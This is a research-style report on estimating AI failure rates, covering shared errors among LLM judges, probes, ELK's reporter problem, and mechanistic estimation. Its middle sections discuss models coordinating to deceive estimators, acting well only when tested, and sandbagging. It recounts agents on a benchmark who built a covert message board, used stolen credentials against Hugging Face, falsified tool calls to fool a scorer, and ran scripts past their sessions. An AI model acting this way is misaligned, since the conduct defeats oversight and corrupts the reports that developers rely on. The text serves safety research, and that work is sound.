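Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were both more accurate. On Helm, coming from the same company was associated with an extra 2.2 percentage points of agreement, while the regression predicts an extra 13.5 points when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Company and architecture mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where they added 6.6 and 7.6 points, while the same difference in accuracy added 5.

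Using a checker from a different vendor does not guarantee independent errors, particularly if the developer chooses the most accurate one available. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Errors in the answer key could explain some of this agreement. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer, and researchers will count it as a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. This could partly explain the link between accuracy and agreement, but it can't easily explain why models from the same company are more alike.

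*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models answered wrongly, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100% across these questions. Some of the unanimous answers may reflect faults in the test, but where the answer key is right, no way of combining the models' answers would have revealed the error.

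Recent work suggests that shared errors remain common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a benchmark on which the models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is higher than the 2025 study's, but the benchmark covers one legal system and uses different questions, so the difference does not establish a trend.

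### What shared errors do to a model's marks

When no answer key is available, evaluators often use a language model as a judge of other models' answers. Kim and colleagues simulated the simplest version, in which the judge answers each question itself and marks another model's answer as correct if it matches. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake:

Pr[accepts | model wrong] = Pr[judge wrong | model wrong] × Pr[same answer | both wrong].

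Suppose the judge misses half of the questions that the studied model gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge accepts 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the model's errors. If they chose at random among three wrong options, it would accept about 17%.

The judge also makes the opposite mistake, rejecting right answers to questions it got wrong. In the study, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones. Some also gave particularly inflated marks to models from their own company. A model that marked its own answers this way would give itself 100% if it always gave the same answer to the same question.

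Of these results, this is the closest to estimating a failure rate, since a model's failure rate on a test is 1 minus its accuracy. The researchers recommend using ground-truth labels to measure the error for each combination of judge and model. A correction that works for one model may fail for another that is more like the judge.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. It used a more realistic kind of judge, which read free-text answers and decided whether each was correct without a reference answer. The researchers first needed a way to measure how much two models resemble each other.

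Simple agreement won't do, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability, averaged over the questions, that the two models give the same answer when each picks one according to its own probabilities for the options. The chance level, c_exp, is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that give the right answer as much probability as these do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means agreement at the chance level, and 1 is the maximum.

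Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. By chance they agree on the right answer with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and on the same wrong one with probability 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.013, so c_exp is about 0.653. If they actually agree 74% of the time, κ is (0.74 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.25.

Nine judges marked answers from a pool of 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models both deserve higher marks and resemble good judges. Controlling for the models' accuracy still left a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

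Such favouritism can lead a developer who relies on the judge to pick the less accurate of two models. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, graded with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the study compared each model only with models from other developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The models date from early 2025 or before. The evidence is also correlational, and the researchers note that establishing cause and effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which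 nobody yet knows how to do.

They also found evidence that a less accurate model can be useful if it makes different mistakes. In 180 experiments, they trained a stronger model on answers from a weaker one. The stronger model improved more when the two models' mistakes had been less similar before training, and this effect was weaker but still present after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy. If the same applies to checking, the most accurate checker may not be the one that finds the most failures. But this extrapolates from training, and none of these experiments had a model forecast its failure rate or used a probe to estimate one.

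### Does a panel of judges help?

Using several judges reduces the influence of any single one, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. For the questions on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors. Majority voting improves accuracy on questions that most models get right, but it can make a common mistake more frequent. If each model has a 70% chance of making the same mistake, a majority of three will make it 78% of the time.

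A better method of counting votes can recover some of the loss. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes one that accounts for which judges tend to vote together. In one of the paper's examples, two of three judges tend to agree when the right answer is no and disagree when it is yes. If those two vote yes and the third votes no, the majority vote is yes. But their agreement is evidence that the right answer is no, and in this example that evidence outweighs their votes.

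More judges don't necessarily solve the problem. In some cases, every judge does better than chance, but a method that assumes the judges are independent provably keeps making errors at a constant rate however many judges it uses. A method that models the dependence between them can bring the error rate down towards zero.

In the paper's tests with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, its best method was right 90% of the time when judging whether a passage answers a question, compared with 82% for a weighted majority vote. It also did better at detecting toxic comments (79% against 72%) and factual errors in summaries (68% against 61%). The method learns which judges tend to vote together without needing labelled answers. But a unanimous wrong vote may look the same as a unanimous right one, so the method can't be relied on to uncover a blind spot that all the judges share.

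At the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Balasubramanian and colleagues presented results for a larger panel. For each pair of judges they estimated a *coupling*, which is positive if the two tend to vote yes together more than the right answer and their individual tendencies would explain. The averages were as follows:

| Pair of judges | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
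| Both Anthropic | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.316 |
| Both Meta | 0.397 | 0.488 | 0.152 |
| Both DeepSeek | 0.475 | 0.572 | 0.098 |
| Different families | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.111 |

The researchers conclude that coupling is consistently higher within a family than between families, which is true of eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was DeepSeek on summaries, where coupling within the family was slightly lower than the average between families. That figure comes from a single pair, because the panel had only two DeepSeek models.

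The last row matters more to a developer looking for an independent checker. Coupling between families was positive on all three tasks, and on relevance it was nearly as high as within the Anthropic and Meta families. Switching to another company's model would therefore have removed little of the dependence in the relevance task, though considerably more in the toxicity task.

### Checking its own work or another model's

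These results suggest that a different model should usually be a better checker than the studied model itself, but they don't include a direct comparison. Kaddour and colleagues came closer to one when they had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini rate their own and each other's patches. Both models preferred GPT-5.2-Codex's patches, but GPT-5.2-Codex's preference was 4 percentage points stronger.

If neither model favoured its own work, the two preferences should be about equal, so the difference suggests a bias of about 2 points per model. Each model overestimated its own patches by at least 38 points, so swapping reviewers would have done little to correct the average estimate.

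However, average ratings can't show whether the two reviewers missed the same failures. They could be equally overconfident but overlook different bugs, and then using both would still help. To find out, a researcher would have both models review the same patches, run the tests, and look only at the patches that failed. Suppose each reviewer passes 60% of these. If their misses were independent, about 36% would get past both. If 55% get past both, the second reviewer catches only another 5% of the failed patches.

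The same precaution applies to the labels used to train a probe. If a developer has the studied model, or a closely related one, decide which past runs were failures, the probe will learn to treat the failures that the labelling model misses as successes. Testing the probe on held-out runs won't reveal the problem if the same model labelled those runs too.

A developer could also divide the work to use the similarity between estimator and model where it helps. The studied model would predict its own output, and a different model or an ordinary test program would judge whether the predicted output was a failure. This makes sense for outputs short enough for the model to predict in full, but not for an hour of edits and test runs.

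## Could the model and its estimator coordinate to mislead?

When the estimator and the studied model share a blind spot, the estimator misses a failure unintentionally, by making the same mistake as the studied model. An estimate can also be too low because the training process, or the model itself, favours low estimates.

### Three causes of a falsely low estimate

Suppose the coding assistant files false test reports on 1% of tasks, and an estimator puts the rate at 0.2%. The estimate may be too low because both make the same honest mistake of treating a summary line as proof of a clean check.

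Selection can produce the same gap without anyone trying to deceive. Suppose a developer trains two versions of the assistant and releases the one with the lower estimated failure rate. Version A fails on 2% of tasks and the estimator catches 90% of its failures, so its estimated rate is 1.8%. Version B fails on 3% of tasks, but the estimator catches only half of its failures, so its estimated rate is 1.5%. The developer releases B, which fails more often, because the estimator misses more of its failures.

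Training can do this on a finer scale. If the developer penalises every run that the estimator flags, the model can avoid the penalty by failing less often or by failing in ways that the estimator misses. *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, warns that penalties for bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid being penalised. The post applies this warning to training and to developers who keep adjusting a model until its test results improve.

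Coordinated misreporting needs something more, which is an aim that a low estimate serves, such as getting the assistant's work accepted.

More varied labels should reduce honest shared error. To limit selection, a developer can keep at least one estimator out of both training and the choice of which version to release. Neither measure is sure to work against coordination if the model can tell which of its runs someone will label. One cause can also produce another, since training that rewards low estimates might teach a model to recognise when someone is estimating its behaviour and to answer accordingly.

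### What coordination requires

For the model and its estimator to coordinate, a low estimate must first serve some aim of the model's. An aim here means a stable tendency to produce whatever outputs lead to a certain result, with or without anything like a human intention. Getting its work accepted would be a sufficient aim. *Returning to ARC* describes a more worrying case, a system that aims to be deployed as widely as possible and would therefore do whatever it took to look well behaved in every evaluation. Further training would reward that appearance, so it might make the system more capable without changing its aim.

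The model must also recognise that someone is estimating its behaviour. In self-prediction this is obvious, because "Would you report that the tests passed if they failed?" is a question about reliability. Recognising a test task is harder, since a good test looks like ordinary work. But the model has to recognise both if anyone compares its answers with its behaviour, because an assistant that denies filing false reports and then files them on labelled tasks will soon be caught.

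Finally, the copy that does the work and the copy that answers the questions must follow compatible policies. They usually run in separate conversations and can't see each other's output, but they may not need to, because they have the same weights. One copy can estimate how the other would handle a question by considering how it would handle the question itself. "Deny faults when asked" is also simple enough for both to adopt without any agreement, and the copy answering the questions can follow it without information about a particular run.

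A selective policy is harder for copies of a model to coordinate on without communicating. Suppose the assistant files false reports only when it judges that nobody will check the log. For its predictions to hold up in an audit, the predicting copy has to make the same judgment as the working copy in each case. But it sees only a short description, while the working copy has seen an hour of edits and test runs, and copies with identical weights can still reach different conclusions from different information. The self-prediction training that Binder and colleagues tried did not consistently help copies of a model coordinate, which suggests that this ability doesn't come automatically with better self-prediction.

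### How this applies to each method

A model can misstate a self-prediction by changing one word, or a failure rate by changing one number. A developer can make this somewhat harder by asking related questions in separate conversations. If the model's forecasts for 1,000 individual tasks imply an average failure rate of 4%, but it gives 0.5% when asked about the whole set, at least one of those figures is wrong. A model that always gives the same low number would pass this check, but its forecasts would be useless for telling risky tasks from safe ones. The developer could detect that with a modest set of labelled results, but couldn't tell from them whether the model didn't know which tasks were risky or had a policy of answering low.

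A probe can't take part in a plan to mislead, because it is only a list of weights that a developer has fitted to labelled runs. Any coordination must therefore come from the studied model alone, which produces the activations that the probe reads. The model could try to make its activations during a false report resemble those during an accurate one. This would require some control over its activations and, unless training had already shaped them to evade the probe, some idea of what the probe measures.

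An easier way for the model to mislead is to behave well whenever someone is collecting labels. It can do this without knowing that the probe exists. The probe then trains only on honest mistakes, and deliberate false reports may look quite different in the activations. The probe's measured true positive rate could be excellent without showing how well it detects deliberate false reports, which are the failures that matter most.

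### ELK's reporter problem

A probe can also mislead without any control or concealment by the model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem, often shortened to ELK, with a vault that protects a diamond. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, even though the footage doesn't show it.

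The obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers, but only for situations simple enough that they can be sure what happened. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly in situations that people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that. In every training situation the person's belief is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, which is when the developer needs the reporter.

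For the coding assistant, let k(x) be what the model has worked out about whether its report is false, and let h(x) be what a reviewer would conclude from the report and the log. If k(x) = h(x) on all the labelled runs, fitting to those runs cannot distinguish a reporter of k (the direct translator) from a reporter of h (the human simulator). Suppose that in use the assistant's reports are false on 1% of tasks and a reviewer would be fooled by half of them. The direct translator gives the correct rate of 1%, while the human simulator gives 0.5%. An audit by the same reviewer would also find 0.5%, which would seem to confirm the human simulator's incorrect estimate.

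Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If the reviewer mislabels 20 of 2,000 training runs, the human simulator's answers still match every label, while the direct translator's answers fail to match 20, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because the problem exists even without them.

They do not claim that training would produce the human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would translate directly, since the predictor has already done the work of understanding the situation. But they look for a training strategy that holds up in the worst case, and reject a strategy if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails. So the argument shows that good performance on labelled cases does not guarantee direct translation, but it does not estimate how likely a particular probe is to have the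 problem.

A simple linear probe could act as a human simulator only if the model's activations already represent something close to whether a reviewer would accept the answer. That seems unlikely in a small model that answers trivia questions. It is more plausible in an assistant trained for a long time on human approval, because predicting what a reviewer will accept helps it get that approval.

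Rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state would penalize a simple human simulator, which needs only the footage and the actions, but a modified one could still earn the reward. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. If a reviewer would think it 90% likely that the tests had passed, the reporter would answer yes for 90% of internal states and no for the rest. Its answers would then depend on the activations without conveying any of the model's information about the tests. Where simulating a person is much simpler than translating the internal state, this method is also simpler than translating, so training might still produce it.

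The reporter problem comes from the labels and doesn't involve a plan, so even a model with no aims could have it. But a model with a goal of getting its reports accepted would produce more of the cases that fool a reviewer, which would widen the gap between k and h.

### Evidence on the preconditions

No study described here has found a model coordinating with an estimator of its failure rate. The evidence covers each precondition for coordination separately.

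*Returning to ARC* states that AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated, but gives no data. Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out that the newest models had recognised their tests, which is a much weaker finding. A model may also recognise a test only partly, noticing that the task looks artificial without knowing what the evaluator measures. To mislead an estimator, it needs at least a rough idea of what is being measured.

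OpenAI's sandbagging test shows that a model can deliberately lower a measured result when it has a reason to. But the reason was in the text the model had just read, and the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do this without such a prompt. The model's self-reports also didn't fully hide the underperformance. Even most of the confessions that counted as misses admitted the wrong answers, which a fully coordinated policy would have concealed.

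Lindsey's experiments on introspection also tested whether models can control their internal states. Lindsey told Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, and measured how strongly their activations represented that word. The representation was stronger when the models were told to think about the word than when they were told not to, but in both cases it was stronger than for unmentioned words. So the models had some control, but they could not switch a representation off. Making a word more or less prominent in the activations also falls far short of hiding the signs of a false report from a probe whose weights the model has never seen. Researchers have had more success getting models to evade probes by training against them, but in that case the trainer selects for evasion, so the results don't show that a model would do the same unprompted.

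### OpenAI's agents and the benchmark scorer

The most extensive evidence on copies of a model working together comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents got around this. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

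The agents installed software from a shared store, and one of them found that it could leave messages there in directory names. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They then concluded from the benchmark's published description that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Much of their later work aimed to fool that scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

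A benchmark score estimates how often a model succeeds, so an agent that fakes a pass on an impossible task makes the estimated failure rate too low. In that respect the agents did coordinate to corrupt an estimate. They had an aim that a false result would serve, knew that something would score them, and shared methods. Several agents also tried to find out how the scoring worked by setting up scripts that would keep running after they had submitted their answers and post details of the scorer's activity to the board. One script revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer.

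The agents put most of their effort into changing the record. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), an agent had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran, or output that the command had not produced. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests of the technique. The agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too.

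The agents had also misjudged the evaluation. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to defeat, and they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Recognising an evaluation is therefore easier than knowing how it works. Recognising this one was not hard, because the instructions told the agents that using any other approach would count as a failure.

There is some evidence that copies of a model reach the same ideas separately. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes on the board independently, about five hours apart. At least three seem to have falsified tool calls before another agent's version spread, although the reconstructed times are uncertain. Agents also understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar AIs working on similar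 tasks.

However, the agents had a message board, so their behaviour doesn't show what they could have done without communicating. Even with the board, they sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to wait. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead. If copies need this much communication to carry out a complicated plan, they should find it difficult to carry one out without any, though they wouldn't need to communicate to follow a simple policy such as denying faults.

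Some agents knowingly put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early for an experiment on the scorer, having concluded that its own prospects were already poor. This is a kind of deliberate underperformance, and a developer who relied on the resulting scores would have underestimated what those agents could do. But the agents accepted bad scores to learn how to cheat, not to make the model look weak. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain part of their willingness to help.

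The agents worked together against the scorer, which was the estimator in this case and had no part in the plan. This differs from coordinated misreporting, which requires the estimator to work with the model.

### Using a model to investigate itself

The investigation came closer to that situation than the attack did. The transcripts were too long to read by hand, with many running to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. The rest were instances of an internal OpenAI research model that the investigators could not access.

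GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking label. Sol's first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second instance review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board.

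Any of the three causes could explain such a reading. The analysing model may share the agents' view of what counts as permission, which would be an honest shared error. Training may have favoured charitable summaries. Or the model may have recognised agents like itself and covered for them. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific evidence that either instance had deliberately played down the deception. They never noticed GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have, and they say their method is not robust to such lying.

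The model also missed falsified tool calls in its search, including some by the agent that had founded the board, so the true share of affected transcripts is probably above 7%. The investigators attribute the misses mainly to complexity, because the falsification often happened in background processes that are hard to follow. That explanation is reasonable, but the count alone can't confirm it. Comparing the model's results with human readings of a random sample of transcripts would show how much it missed. Running another developer's model on the same sample would help show whether the misses were particular to GPT-5.6 Sol.

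The findings are fairly reassuring about whether the agents meant to deceive people. The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by humans. Many wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. However, these findings also come largely from searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model inclined to protect the agents would most likely have left out evidence that they meant to deceive people.

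### Why coordination may be hard to sustain

Sampling exposes a false claim about common behaviour, whatever the reason for it. If the assistant states that it files false reports on 0.1% of tasks but the true rate is 5%, the chance of finding no false reports in 100 randomly chosen and correctly labelled runs is less than 1%. Blandfort and Pawar refuted the models' denials about forbidden tools simply by running the tests.

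Current self-reports are also too inconsistent to look like a well-executed policy. The Gemini model whose forecast of its own reward hacking depended on the wording of the instructions would have trouble coordinating with an estimator. Coding agents overestimate their chance of success so badly that a developer needs only a few dozen results to see that their estimates are unreliable. But inconsistency is stronger evidence about a model's competence than about its aims. A model could tend to give flattering answers but do so inconsistently, and further training might make the answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

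Drexler (2019) makes a broader argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report on building advanced AI as a collection of separate services. He holds that developers can readily avoid collusion among question-answering systems, even superintelligent ones, and could therefore use them to work on AI safety. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he adapts the argument, treating collusion as a problem in game theory and looking for conditions that would make it a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system. The more the systems differ and the more independent they are, the harder it is for them to settle on the same false answer, and one that refuses to collude can expose the others.

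Suppose each of 20 estimators has a 10% chance of giving an honest answer when the rest give a false one. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one answers honestly is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 are copies of one model and make the same choice, the chance stays at 10%. Drexler's argument therefore supports using different systems, but it gives little reassurance about a self-estimate, where the studied model and the estimator are as alike as two systems can be. Even with different systems, a disagreement shows only that at least one answer is false, and the developer still has to find out which.

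The events on the message board are a partial test of the argument. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others to a human, the chance of no report would have been about 6 in a million. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered reporting the others, and none that did. The agents did not all behave alike. One refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, but these differences didn't lead to exposure.

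This is far from a refutation, because the agents came from only two models, both made by OpenAI, and nothing in the setting encouraged them to report. Some agents noted that there was no user to notify, and others decided that reporting wasn't their task. Drexler is concerned with what developers could arrange, and they could give agents a clear way to report and reward them for using it.

Diversity also doesn't help with the reporter problem. If several developers train reporters for different models on labels from the same reviewers, the reporters could all learn to predict what those reviewers would believe. They would then agree with one another even where the reviewers were wrong, without having colluded.

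### Rare failures and failures confined to deployment

Sampling can catch a misreport only if the failures turn up in the sample. If the assistant estimates its rate of some serious failure at one in a million and the true rate is one in 10,000, a developer with 10,000 labelled runs has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. For rare behaviour, the developer has to rely on the self-estimate for much longer before labelled runs can show that it is wrong.

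Behaviour confined to deployment is harder still, since the model fails where nobody is labelling. Suppose the assistant files a deliberate false report on 1% of tasks when it takes them for real work, and never when it recognises a test. The failure rate in testing then depends on how many tests it fails to recognise:

| Tests recognised | Failure rate in tests | Labelled runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
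|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | about 300 |
| 90% | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 99% | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001% | about 3,000,000 |

The failure rate in use is 1% in every row. If an assistant recognises 99% of tests as tests, a developer who labels 30,000 of them will probably find a few failures and estimate the rate at about one in 10,000, a hundredth of the true rate. Labelling more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

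ARC suggests that a deceptive model's mistakes could expose it. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will probably misjudge the situation occasionally, so it should be more likely to cause a catastrophe in testing than a harmless model, even if both probabilities are tiny. Catastrophic actions are so complex that a harmless model is very unlikely to take one by accident. An estimator that could detect the difference between the two probabilities would identify the deceptive model without measuring either accurately.

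That reasoning works better for catastrophes than for false test reports. A careless assistant also files false reports now and then, so three false reports in 30,000 tests could come from either carelessness or a policy of behaving well under observation. The model might also wait for a signal that no evaluator can fake, such as a particular person's digital signature, before misbehaving. It would then make no revealing mistakes in testing, however many tests the developer ran.

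*Returning to ARC* gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Checking its self-estimates against labelled results can't expose such a model, so self-estimates add little in these cases.

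## What does an independently designed estimator do differently?

A developer who distrusts the coding assistant's self-estimates could ask a model from another family, but that model would probably share some of the assistant's mistakes. A probe would need the assistant's activations and labelled runs. The Alignment Research Center has the most developed programme for estimating failure rates without either. Its researchers want to calculate the rate from the model's weights and a description of the inputs, even if nobody has seen the model fail.

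### Inductive and mechanistic estimates

An *inductive* estimate assumes that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Counting failures in a sample is inductive, and so is using a trained probe. A *mechanistic* estimate is deduced from the structure of the network.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that takes strings of n bits as input. Suppose a rough analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A sampling estimate would be 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about one in ten million if n is 30. It includes the 100 known outputs and leaves its estimate for the other inputs at 0, because nothing in the analysis connects them to the 100.

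According to ARC, even after a hundred ones in a row, the estimator should change its answer only when it receives an explanation of why the network outputs 1. This seems perverse, since the run is good evidence that the next output will be 1, but ARC replies that if the network always outputs 1, something in its structure must explain why.

The rule is strict because training may have shaped the weights to mislead, so a hundred accurate test reports are weak evidence that the next one will be accurate. ARC also applies the rule to the model's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator cannot assume that they are correlated on other inputs.

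Analysing a model's neurons one at a time could miss deception, because a single neuron is too simple to be deceptive but deception could arise from how neurons interact. ARC therefore looks for pieces of the model that are both simple and independent of one another. Many of ARC's methods add up terms between which the estimator has detected no correlation.

The rule does not cover the inputs. Nobody can learn from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, so someone has to collect examples. ARC accepts sampling here because nobody has optimised the world to fool the evaluator. That is reasonable for ordinary requests, but less so when users search for inputs that get around a model's safety training.

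### One step of covariance propagation

*Covariance propagation* is one of the simplest mechanistic methods. It describes the activations in each layer by their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running any inputs through the network.

Suppose the activations in one layer have means μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. If the next step multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W, the new means are exactly Wμ and the new covariance matrix is exactly WΣWᵀ. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The method calculates the means and covariances of the result and treats the new activations as Gaussian (bell-shaped) with those means and covariances. This is an approximation, because activations that are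 never negative can't be Gaussian.

One neuron computes ReLU(z) and another computes ReLU(−z), where z is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each output has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and a mean square of 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

The next layer adds the two together. If they were independent, the variance of the sum would be 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.68. But whenever one neuron is positive the other is zero, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. The variance of the sum is therefore

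0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.159 = 0.36.

This is correct because the sum is the absolute value of z. An estimator that left out the covariance would have given a variance almost twice as high.

A correct variance does not guarantee a correct failure rate. Suppose the network fails when the sum exceeds 3, which happens 0.27% of the time. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance exceeds 3 only 0.013% of the time, about a twentieth of the true rate. A Gaussian with the wrong variance, 0.68, gives 0.38%, which is closer, but only because two errors happen to offset each other.

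ARC tracks *cumulants* to describe the shape of a distribution more accurately. The first two orders are means, variances and covariances, and higher orders capture skewness and relationships among three or more activations. Including more orders usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested related ideas on language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would output a particular token next, given random inputs such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words. For each of eight kinds of input, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, too few for a plain count to find most of the targets even once. They had measured the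 true probabilities using far more runs.

The better of the two activation-based methods takes the activations just before the model picks a token and splits them into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real runs into more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

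The method beat plain sampling but lost to both versions of importance sampling that the researchers tried. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, did barely better than giving the same answer for every target. Before scoring each method, the researchers fitted a curve that mapped its estimates to the true probabilities, because an estimate of zero could otherwise have received an infinite penalty. The comparison therefore shows which estimates were most informative after this correction, which requires knowing some of the true probabilities.

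The activation-based methods were not fully mechanistic either. They relied on sampled activations being representative, and used deduction only to extrapolate beyond them. The task was also very different from a false test report. Each input token was independent of the others, and the "failure" was a single token, which ARC points out a developer could block with a filter.

Importance sampling performed better partly because inputs that produced the target token could be found. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the hash as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Importance sampling would have similar trouble with a model that misbehaves only when it sees a signal that no evaluator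 can forge.

### Better results on random networks

The team then moved to simpler networks, according to the summary of a talk about the project, *Low probability estimation*. Its main result so far is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), basic networks that alternate between multiplying by weights and applying a function such as ReLU. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses a form of cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of an MLP whose weights are random, as they are before training.

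Running a network with n neurons per layer on N sampled inputs takes a number of operations proportional to N × n². ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method achieves comparable accuracy with a number proportional to N × n, so its advantage grows with the network's width. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations.

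The advantage was even greater for rare events. With the computation needed for N runs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. For example, the computation for 10,000 runs might be enough for a usable estimate of the probability of a one-in-a-million event, which a plain count over those runs would miss 99% of the time.

These savings are in arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised it for their hardware. It also performs worse on deeper networks. To find improvements, ARC launched a public contest on networks with eight hidden layers, open to any method, including sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a further round with networks four times deeper.

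The more serious limitation is that random networks do nothing useful. With random weights, the activations stay close to Gaussian, so the method needs to track only the largest departures. Training can make a few complicated relationships among neurons very important, and nothing in the method would select those for tracking. A rule such as "report success if the tests time out" would consist of such relationships.

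### A trained network with 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The networks ARC has studied longest take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these networks has ten parameters and handles sequences of two numbers. ARC's researchers worked out by hand which inputs it gets wrong and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for similar accuracy. For a network with 32 parameters and sequences of three numbers, their method was about as efficient as sampling.

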